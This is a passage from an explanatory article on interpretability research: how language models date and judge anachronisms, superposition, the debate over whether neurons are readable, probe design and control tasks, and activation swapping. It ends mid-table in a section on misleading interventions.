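People were harder to fool. Expert readers judged 48 percent of GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions about the period to be plausible for 1914, compared with 64 percent of GPT-4o's and 80 percent of those from versions of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 200 passages. The readers found the task difficult and often had to look things up. In a different test, experts saw the real passage alongside one answer from each of the three models. They picked the real passage 56 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 25 percent for each.

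Models have improved considerably since then. *Chronologic* sets the scale for its writing tasks so that an authentic passage from the period scores about 90. GPT-4o scores 26, GPT-4.1 scores 44, and two OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, score 71.7 and 71.4. Other language models do the scoring, but in a check on 90 pairs of answers, human readers agreed with the scores about as often as they agreed with each other.

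The remaining errors are mostly in content and tone. GPT-6 Astra's prose matches the intended date almost as well as authentic text does, but its nineteenth-century characters, like those of other recent models, tend to say "thee" and "thou" where real people of the time would not, and the women are too pious. Models can also write with hindsight. Asked to write as a US Army engineer discussing coastal guns in 1861, GPT-4o wrote that the army would keep its new 15-inch smooth-bore guns alongside rifled ones "until rifled technology matures further". All of those words were in use in 1861, but an engineer for whom the question was still open would not have been so confident about the outcome.

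Underwood and colleagues also found that models are better at judging such passages than at writing them. They took answers that had scored below half marks and showed each one to the model that had written it, next to an authentic answer. Every reasoning model chose the authentic answer more often than chance, 71 to 84 percent of the time. So at least some of the knowledge needed to avoid the mistakes was in the model when it made them. One plausible reason for the gap is that a model has to choose each word before the rest of the passage exists when writing, but can read the whole passage when judging.

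The comparison makes the judge's task easier because the judge sees a real passage beside the imitation. A model might also reject its own answer because the answer sounds machine-written, without noticing anything anachronistic. The researchers' detector for machine-written text could still recognize the style of every current model they tested.

In an informal trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 identified specific anachronisms. The researchers showed it four sentences about dress and asked which two did not come from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It dated one of them to around 1825–1835, explaining that by the 1870s a "pelisse" was a garment from costume history and other silks had replaced "gros de Naples". It was right about all four sentences. Even so, Underwood and colleagues find "something slightly theatrical and Holmesian" about a model's account of its own deductions.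 Outdated words are good evidence for a date, but the model may have arrived at the date another way and found the words afterwards.

### What the answers leave open

Written reasoning is similarly limited as evidence. When Claude lists the presidents' terms before sorting them, it can draw on those written dates in everything it writes afterwards. This shows that the model can recall dates and use them once they are written down, but not that it compares dates within its activations when it has to answer immediately, as the Lincoln question usually requires. GPT-5's failures at minimal reasoning effort suggest that a model can be much better at using written dates than at comparing dates internally.

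Failures are just as ambiguous. Llama-3.2-11B got only 4 of the 84 difficult pairs right, even when the prompt included the object's date. Attention may not have carried the date to the token where the model gives its answer, later layers may not have compared the date with the period of the photograph, or the model may have detected the conflict but had a stronger bias toward answering Yes. Each of these would produce the same wrong answer but different activations. Researchers can look for those differences because Meta has published Llama's weights. OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-4.1, so outsiders can study its odd answers about presidential photographs only by asking it more questions.

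## Why a model's activations cannot simply be read

Anyone can run the Lincoln sentence through Llama and print every number it computes. At the word "microphone", the printout would show several thousand numbers for each layer. If the model has retrieved Lincoln's dates, those numbers encode them, but nothing marks which numbers relate to dates.

Training does not reward a model for labelling the quantities it computes, or even for keeping them separate. The penalty depends only on the probability the model gave the next token, so two models that make the same predictions get the same penalty, however differently they store what they compute. A programmer building a timeline into software would name a variable "birth_year" so that colleagues could follow the code, but gradient descent keeps any arrangement that predicts well, including one that spreads a date over a thousand numbers.

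### Arbitrary axes

Suppose a tiny model has a residual stream of just two numbers. The first encodes how recent a thing is and the second how electrical it is, and the activation at "microphone" is (10, 5). A later neuron that needs the recency multiplies the activation by the weights (1, 0) and gets 10. Now rotate everything by about 53 degrees, which turns any pair (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y):

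| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at "microphone" | (10, 5) | (2, 11) |
| Weights that read recency | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Recency that the neuron receives | 10 | 1.2 + 8.8 = 10 |
| Weights that read "electrical" | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| "Electrical" value that the neuron receives | 5 | −1.6 + 6.6 = 5 |

The neurons receive the same inputs, so the two models behave identically. But in the rotated model, 2 and 11 are each a mixture of the microphone's recency and the other property, so someone who inspected them one at a time would learn very little.

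The argument works for a stream of any size. We can apply the same rotation to the embeddings, everything the layers write, and all the weights that read from the stream. Rotation preserves sums, so the layers can still add their outputs. It also preserves the product of an activation with the weights that read it, so every query, key, neuron input and final score is unchanged. The rescaling steps depend mainly on an activation's length, which rotation also preserves. In practice, training programs adjust each number separately, which can make a few axes of a real residual stream stand out, but nothing makes those axes correspond to concepts.

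Neurons differ from the axes of the residual stream because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, a function that turns negative numbers into zero turns the neuron values (3, −4) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the values to (5, 0), the function does not change them, and rotating back gives (3, −4). The rotation has changed the layer's output, so neurons are real units of the model's calculation. That made them the obvious place to look for readable parts.

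### Neurons with several jobs

Researchers found early on that one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called "polysemantic". Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who helped study InceptionV1, recalls how few neurons in language models seemed interpretable. When Anthropic rated the neurons of a small model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

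### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes in its activations, such as a text being about Gettysburg. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked out the idea in 2022 using very small models.

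The simplest case has three features and two numbers. Let the features be Gettysburg, microphones and tomatoes, and give them directions 120 degrees apart:

Gettysburg = (1, 0)
microphones = (−½, √3/2)
tomatoes = (−½, −√3/2)

To read a feature, the model multiplies the activation by that feature's direction and adds up the products. Any direction multiplied by itself gives 1. Any two different ones give −½, so each feature that is present lowers the readings of the other two by half. A neuron that turns negative numbers into zero can clean this up, but only when one feature is present:

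| Present | Activation | Readings (Gettysburg, microphones, tomatoes) | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Gettysburg and microphones | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, both appear at half strength, and when all three are, they cancel out completely. How well this arrangement works depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently present in half of all texts, 57 percent of the texts with any of them have more than one, but if each is present in 1 percent of texts, only about 1 percent do. For rare features, an occasional error is better than storing two features along perpendicular directions and losing the third every time.

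Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off in their experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which a network was given 400 features to store but had only 30 neurons. When the features were common, the network stored about as many as it had neurons and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, it stored more of them.

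This kind of storage may work poorly for anachronisms. Few texts about Gettysburg mention microphones, so a model could represent the two with overlapping directions, and the overlap would rarely cause errors. The Lincoln sentence would then be one of the few where the overlap distorts both representations. This follows from the theory, but researchers have not observed it.

### Room for billions of directions

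In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular. But if a model can tolerate overlaps between −ε and ε, the number of directions that can fit grows very quickly with d. The overlap is the dot product of two directions of length 1, which is zero if they are perpendicular and −½ in the triangle above.

Make N directions by setting each of their d numbers at random to 1/√d or −1/√d. By a standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than ε is at most 2e^(−ε²d/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is less than N²e^(−ε²d/2). This is at most one, and some set of directions must therefore have no bad pairs at all, as long as

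N ≤ e^(ε²d/4)

The formula allows about 130 billion directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 4 E4B, with overlaps of up to 0.2. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions.

A model can use only a few of these directions at a time, because the interference adds up. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02, and the total interference grows with the square root of the number of features present. A hundred other features would disturb a reading by about 0.2, and 2,500 would disturb it by about 1, which is as large as the feature itself.

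Superposition is a more serious obstacle than rotation. If a model had only rotated its features, finding the right 2,560 axes would make them all readable. With superposition, no set of 2,560 axes is enough, and a researcher has to find many more directions without knowing how many there are. Some researchers attempt this with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of such directions.

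### Features that are not simple directions

So far, we have treated every feature as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that this holds in general. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes a version with two parts. First, if two features are present, the activation contains the sum of their directions. Second, the activation extends further along a feature's direction the stronger the feature is, or perhaps the more confident the model is that the feature is present.

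Days of the week are a well-known exception to the simplest picture. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange them in a ring. This keeps Sunday next to Monday, whereas a straight line numbered from 1 to 7 would put them furthest apart. Each day forward is a turn of about 51 degrees, so seven turns lead back to the start.

No single direction can capture a ring. If the days of the week are spaced evenly around a unit circle with Monday at (1, 0), their positions along Monday's direction are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A researcher who measured only this direction would see a value that varies with the day but could not tell Tuesday from Sunday. Measuring a second, perpendicular direction would distinguish them.

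Rings are a fairly mild problem because most existing methods could adapt to features with several dimensions. A discussion on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, separates the idea that features are one-dimensional from the idea that they are linear, meaning that they add and scale properly. If features were not linear, researchers would be "back to the drawing board".

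Hewitt's experiments test what happens when researchers scale or combine steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task.

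One objection is that Hewitt optimized these vectors to have odd effects, so they may not resemble anything the model uses. Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of a "natural" vector, and that the usual alternatives, such as differences between average activations, are odd too. But the experiments show what a model does with vectors supplied from outside, which is weaker evidence about how it stores its own features. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear.

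If years lie along a curve, measuring the gap between two years along a single direction will give the wrong answer for some pairs. And if strength does not scale properly, pushing an activation twice as far along a date direction may not move the date twice as far.

### The same token in different contexts

The meaning of an activation also depends on its position in the text. After "Abraham Lincoln turned on", the next words could be "his critics", where "turned on" means "attacked", or "the lamp", where it means "switched on". At "on", the model has to allow for both meanings, but by the end of "Abraham Lincoln turned on the microphone", only "switched on" is plausible.

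Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in time*, found that such changes are systematic. As a text goes on, the activations vary along more dimensions, and which features occur together depends on the context. Standard sparse autoencoders treat each activation separately, as if its concepts were independent of those at earlier tokens. Lubana and colleagues built a version that splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from the earlier text and a part that is new. Existing autoencoders had significant trouble with garden-path sentences, which readers misinterpret until a later word corrects them, but the new version handled these sentences.

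A direction that separates short anachronistic test sentences from possible ones at the twelfth token might not detect anachronism two thousand tokens into a novel, where the activation also reflects the setting, the characters and the plot.

An activation can also represent a word that has not appeared yet, because the model's task is to predict the next word. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to respond to unrelated things. In many of those cases, it was detecting that "boat" came next. The tool used to analyze its context covered only earlier words, so it did not show this.

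### Spread over tokens and layers

Even a perfectly readable activation would hold only part of the judgement. A model might retrieve Lincoln's dates at "Lincoln" in an early layer and the microphone's at "microphone", compare them several layers later, and produce the verdict only at the end of the question. Someone who examined only one of these places would see one step, such as a date or the verdict, without the rest of the computation.

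Researchers also worried that layers might encode information differently, so that a direction found in one layer would mean nothing in another. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested this by moving the outputs of neurons to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which helps researchers follow a piece of information through a model.

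The same Anthropic study found that facts are spread across many neurons. The researchers usually had to alter a large number of neurons to corrupt a model's answer about one fact. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact, so the parts are readable even though no single neuron contains the fact.

### The dispute over neurons

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. The essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

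*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata explains the neuron for cats and cars as a response to a V shape they share. Cammarata blames architectural problems and weak tools for the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, rather than the combinations of unrelated things that superposition would suggest.

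Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion about language models to neurons that grow offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

The number of neurons with "one job" depends on what counts as one job. The Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Cammarata treats these as related and warns against relying too much on any single score. A neuron that groups an event with the technology of its time could help a model judge anachronism by era, without comparing dates.

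In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas more formally on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of its neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a separate model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and even a vague description of a "Colorado" neuron would rule out most passages. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is harder to do with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

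Shone and Dunlap look at a neuron's output instead. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation:

contribution = activation × w

Since w never changes, a neuron can fire on very different inputs and still make the same contribution. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, though its output has a single function, and an automated description of those inputs does not mention "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

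This result supports Cammarata's general view but doesn't confirm the 90 percent, because it concerns a different question. The John neuron shows why the question matters, since knowing that the neuron adds "John" doesn't help us determine whether a model's text is about the Bible or computer security.

### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not among the neurons of the feed-forward layers, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and partly because the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

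Gemma 4 E4B has 430,080 neurons across its layers, and all of them write to the same 2,560-dimensional residual stream. That is 168 neurons for each dimension. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their outputs could not all be perpendicular, so the residual stream would still be hard to read.

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly question how much it changes. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated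 that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because researchers could describe what 90 percent of a model's neurons respond to and still explain almost nothing the model does with them.

Larger models also tend to use more neurons per token, which leaves more to interpret. In the Goodfire paper, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the model's experts, and its prediction penalty rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the increase to the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because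 the largest model has many more neurons. The number rose with size in all four families of models without experts, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them.

This pseudonymous work also points out that Goodfire left one always-active expert untouched. If that expert is counted, Goodfire kept about 18 percent of the active neurons rather than 7.8 percent. The 2.9 percent figure is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide more serious damage to a rarely used ability such as spotting anachronisms.

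### From readable neurons to a judgement

Suppose that Cammarata is right and that every neuron active at the end of the Lincoln question has an accurate label. It is then possible to calculate how much each one pushes directly towards the answer. Apart from a final rescaling, the last activation is a sum of the embedding, the outputs of attention and the contributions of all the neurons. Let u be the output matrix's row for "Yes" minus its row for "No". The part of the difference between their scores that comes directly from the neurons is

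activation₁ × (w₁ · u) + activation₂ × (w₂ · u) + …

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. Each term is one neuron's direct push towards "Yes".

Suppose that one of the largest terms belongs to a neuron labelled "historical person with modern device". Even if the label is correct, we can't tell from it whether the model compared dates. The neuron could fire because earlier layers subtracted one date from the other, or because of a co-occurrence shortcut or an era stereotype. To distinguish these causes, a researcher has to trace what feeds into the neuron and then check whether changing those inputs changes the answer.

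The calculation also leaves out indirect effects. A neuron in layer 10 may add nothing to the score for "Yes" but determine whether a hundred neurons in layer 30 fire. The 286,000 neurons at work on a token form about 40 billion pairs. Neurons in the same layer cannot affect each other at that token, but far too many pairs remain to check one by one. Labels for neurons also do not cover attention, which would have to carry information about Lincoln's dates to the word "microphone".

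If a model's answer depends on small contributions from many neurons, switching off one neuron may have no visible effect, even if the group is essential. A researcher who tested the neurons individually could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

For narrower tasks, researchers have begun to work out how a model's parts combine. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. They also found small sets of neurons that the model uses to get from a city to its state, and from the state to its capital. This resembles part of the Lincoln judgement, since the model must recall one fact to reach another. But the city task ends with a lookup, while recognising an anachronism requires comparing two facts.

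Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of this kind, breaking a model into parts and explaining how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work with more immediate uses in AI safety. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so checking what they write may miss more.

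Many practical questions can be answered without a complete account, but a single neuron is often not the best tool for answering them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier can combine weak evidence across a whole activation, including evidence that no single neuron carries.

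## Finding a concept with labelled examples

To train a probe, or small classifier, to detect anachronism from a model's activations, a researcher would:

1. write several hundred sentences, and label each one 1 if it is anachronistic and 0 if it is possible
2. run every sentence through the model and save the activation at one chosen token and layer
3. use most of the activations to find weights that separate the 1s from the 0s
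4. check how well those weights classify the sentences left out of step 3.

The token has to be "microphone" or a later one, because the clash cannot appear earlier. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt, where the activation can draw on the whole prompt but the model has not yet generated anything. Researchers usually repeat the procedure at every layer to see where the property becomes readable.

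For a yes-or-no property, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the sentence is anachronistic. If w · h + b is 0, p is 50 percent, and if it is 2, p is 88 percent. The probe is trained with the same penalty as the language model, with the correct label in place of the correct next token. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses the same kind of probe, without b, as a baseline for detecting made-up answers.

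For a quantity such as a year, ridge regression finds the w and b that minimize

sum of (year − w · h − b)² over all sentences + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The last term discourages large weights, and logistic probes usually include it too. It matters because each activation in Gemma 4 E4B has 2,560 numbers and there are only 600 sentences, so some choice of w will almost always separate the 1s from the 0s perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training sentences is therefore not evidence that the probe has found the concept. The confabulation study also compresses each activation from 2,048 numbers to 16 before fitting the probe. It fits the compression using only the training sentences, so that no information about the test sentences reaches the probe.

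A difference vector is simpler still. It is the average activation for the anachronistic sentences minus the average for the possible ones. With n minimal pairs, this is the same as averaging the difference within each pair:

v = (1/n) × [(h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + … + (hₙ⁺ − hₙ⁻)]

where h⁺ comes from the anachronistic sentence and h⁻ from the possible one. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used such vectors to distinguish impossible events from merely improbable ones, among other categories. They recorded the activation at the full stop that ends each sentence. To classify a new pair, they checked which of its two activations extended further along v.

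Because a difference vector requires so little fitting, it is less likely than a probe to pick up chance patterns in the training sentences. But it includes every average difference between the two groups. If the anachronistic sentences are also longer, the vector will partly encode length.

### Designing a probe for anachronism

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that probes activations for anachronism, or for false presuppositions such as the one in "What did Lincoln say into the microphone?" *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), for example, tests models' answers rather than their activations. A study of anachronism would need a carefully designed dataset, because a probe can be fitted to any difference between the anachronistic examples and the others.

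The most obvious dataset would contain anachronistic sentences, such as Lincoln turning on a microphone or a man speaking into an iPhone at Iwo Jima, and possible ones, such as Lincoln opening a letter or a soldier loading a rifle. A probe could classify all of these correctly by detecting words for gadgets. But it would also wrongly label as anachronistic a sentence in which Dwight Eisenhower, who retired to a farm at Gettysburg, turns on a microphone there.

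Minimal pairs remove this shortcut. One pair keeps the microphone and replaces Lincoln with Eisenhower, and another keeps Lincoln and replaces the microphone with something he could have used. Neither the device nor the name alone then determines the label. But a probe could still add a score for "modern device" to a score for "person from long ago" and label any sentence with a high total as anachronistic.

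Crossed pairs rule that out too, but they need objects that no longer exist. The Crystal Palace stood in London from 1851 to 1936, and the Twin Towers stood in New York from the early 1970s to 2001. Queen Victoria could have visited only the first, and Bill Clinton, who was born in 1946, only the second. As with the presidents and queens, no sum of separate scores for the person and the building can sort all four sentences correctly. If a linear probe sorts them correctly, the model must have combined the person and the building in a nonlinear step.

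That step doesn't have to involve dates. Even a network with random weights mixes its inputs nonlinearly, which might be enough for a probe to memorize the four pairs. The test pairs should therefore use people and buildings that are not in the training pairs, and the researcher should check that the method fails on an untrained copy of the model.

Other test sets address the remaining shortcuts:

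| Test set | Example | What success would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out technologies | Train on microphones and laptops, test on X-ray machines and zips | The probe has learned more than a list of modern words |
| Close dates | Charles Darwin, who died in 1882, using a telephone (possible) or driving a petrol car (impossible) | The activations distinguish dates only a few years apart, which broad era stereotypes cannot do |
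| Contemporaries seldom mentioned together | Lincoln meeting Lydia Koidula | The probe does not simply detect rare pairings |
| Denials | "Lincoln had no microphone at Gettysburg" | The probe responds to what the sentence claims, as well as to the words in it |

The researcher should first drop any items that the model cannot date, because a failure on close dates could otherwise be one of recall.

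Probes for other properties show why such tests matter. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) trained a probe for temporal preference, roughly whether the near or the distant future matters more, on texts that only implied it. The probe worked almost as well on texts with explicit time words, so it had not just learned the vocabulary of its training set. But *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites research in which probes for truth worked on similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but not on very different ones. A probe trained on examples like Lincoln using a microphone might likewise miss the anachronism when the word "refueling" appears in a speech from 1712.

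A probe could also be detecting surprise. Adding up the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities gives a score for the whole sentence:

log p(sentence) = log p(token₁) + log p(token₂ given token₁) + …

One baseline is to label the less probable sentence in each pair as the anachronistic one. If this does as well as the probe, the probe may be detecting only that difference in probability. Lepori and colleagues made this comparison for impossible events, and in models with at least two billion parameters their difference vectors did as well as the baseline or better.

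Pairs that the baseline gets wrong are the most useful. Lincoln could have answered a telegram but not a telephone, yet "Lincoln answered the telephone" may well be more probable than "Lincoln answered the telegram", because people write "answered the telephone" so often. A probe that gets many such pairs right cannot be relying on sentence probability.

### What the probe contributes

A high score may also reflect what the probe has memorized. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so that "microphone" might always count as a past-tense verb. A probe can learn such labels only by recognizing each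 word and memorizing its label. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was barely more accurate than the linear probe, but it could memorize almost any labels, so its accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

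An anachronism probe could have a control task in which each technology gets a random label, to test how well the probe can memorize labels for individual words. Testing on held-out technologies already guards against memorization, since a probe can't memorize labels for words that weren't in its training data.

Other controls test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes on them. The original probes did better than the new ones at all 50 combinations of task and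 layer in the main results. For anachronism, one could shuffle the labels among sentences that mention the same technology.

For probes that predict a number, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares errors instead:

error reduction = 1 − (probe's error ÷ error of a probe trained on shuffled values)

If a date probe is off by 20 years on average and one trained on shuffled dates is off by 80, the error reduction is 0.75.

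*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels reflects only the probe. The paper tested a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method learned random labels with 74 percent accuracy, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective method in the study, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

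Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present and easy to extract. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments where a linear probe could distinguish true statements from false ones in a model's early to middle layers. In later layers, the information was either lost or no longer linearly separable. A model can therefore give a wrong answer even when a probe could tell true from false using its earlier activations. The full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* gives the answer "Mostly Not", but how often this happens is disputed.

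In the study of temporal preference, the probe was most accurate at layer 26, where it got 99.2 percent of its test examples right. But interventions changed the model's behaviour most at other layers. To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the output.

### Steering and swapping

The simplest intervention is to add a steering vector, here a multiple α of a direction v:

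h′ = h + αv

If v has length 1, the activation now extends α further along v and is otherwise unchanged. For the Lincoln sentence, a researcher could subtract the anachronism direction from the activation at "microphone" and see whether the model becomes less likely to answer "Yes, anachronistic".

A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so the researcher should compare the result with that of a random vector of the same length. The direction might also make "Yes" more likely whatever the question, which the researcher can check by reversing the question. Pushing the activation towards anachronism should make "Yes" more likely when the question is "Is this an anachronism?" and less likely when it is "Could this have happened?" Lepori and colleagues report preliminary evidence that their vectors can steer what a model writes.

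Swapping activations between two runs avoids having to choose a direction or a strength. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with two unfinished sentences, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first sentence and saves one component's activation, then runs the model on the second with the saved activation in place of that component's own. If the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component is probably important for recalling where the landmark is.

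The same method could locate parts of the anachronism judgement. A researcher would save the model's activations from the Eisenhower sentence and insert them as it processes the Lincoln sentence, one token and layer at a time, to see which swaps change the answer from Yes to No. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) did this with two statements, one that Chicago is in Canada and one that Toronto is. Three groups of activations affected the answer. The first probably represented the city, and the last directly encoded the model's answer. The researchers suspected that the middle group represented whether the statement was true, and went on to study that group.

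Measuring more than the two answers expected to change helps show whether an intervention merely disrupts the model's recall. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the year they named. The swap raised the score of the correct answer for the new year and lowered the score of the correct answer for the old year, but had little effect on answers from other years. General disruption should have changed those answers too.

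Swapping a whole activation still changes several things at once. Replacing Lincoln's activation with Eisenhower's changes the profession and the name as well as the dates. To test whether the dates matter, a researcher has to swap only the part that encodes them.

### Distributed alignment search

In distributed alignment search, the researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the model might follow, then uses training to look for a direction in the activations that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables.

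van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied the method to prompts such as "In 1950, there". The natural next word is "was" for a past year and "is" or "will" for a present or future one, so the proposed algorithm has one variable, the year, which determines the tense. The search uses pairs of prompts, called the base and the source. Suppose the base names 1950 and the source names 2040. The researcher replaces how far the base activation extends along a direction v with how far the source activation does:

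h′ = h(base) + [v · h(source) − v · h(base)] × v

According to the algorithm, giving the base the year 2040 should change "was" to "is" or "will". Gradient descent adjusts v, keeping the language model's weights fixed, until the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction for as many training pairs as possible. If the variable needs more than one dimension, the search learns a rotation of the activation and swaps several of the rotated axes.

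The researcher then tests the result on new pairs:

interchange accuracy = pairs in which the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction ÷ all pairs

Some pairs give the expected output even if the swap does nothing. If the year is 1950 in the base and 1870 in the source, the correct output is "was" both before and after the swap. Such pairs made up 14 percent of the test set, and swapping along a random direction also scored 14 percent. The learned direction worked across a wide range of layers. The same search on an untrained model scored zero.

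The researchers also took source activations from arithmetic problems containing numbers such as 1876. In some early layers, these swaps controlled the tense more than 90 percent of the time. In those layers, the direction seems to encode a number that looks like a year, whether or not it refers to one. The researchers could not have learned this from interchange accuracy on the original prompts.

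A good test for anachronisms would use two historically possible sentences, one in which Lincoln sends a telegram and one in which Obama turns on a microphone. Copying only the model's representation of the object's date from the second sentence into the first should make the model judge the first sentence anachronistic, because it would then represent Lincoln as using a device from 1877. Neither original sentence is anachronistic, so the test cannot succeed by copying over a judgement that the sentence is anachronistic.

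### Directions that only seem to matter

A swap along a learned direction can change the answer as predicted even if the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first encodes the person's century, but no later layer reads it. The second pushes the model towards "No", but it is normally zero for both sentences:

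| | Century (unread) | Push towards "No" |
|---|---|---|
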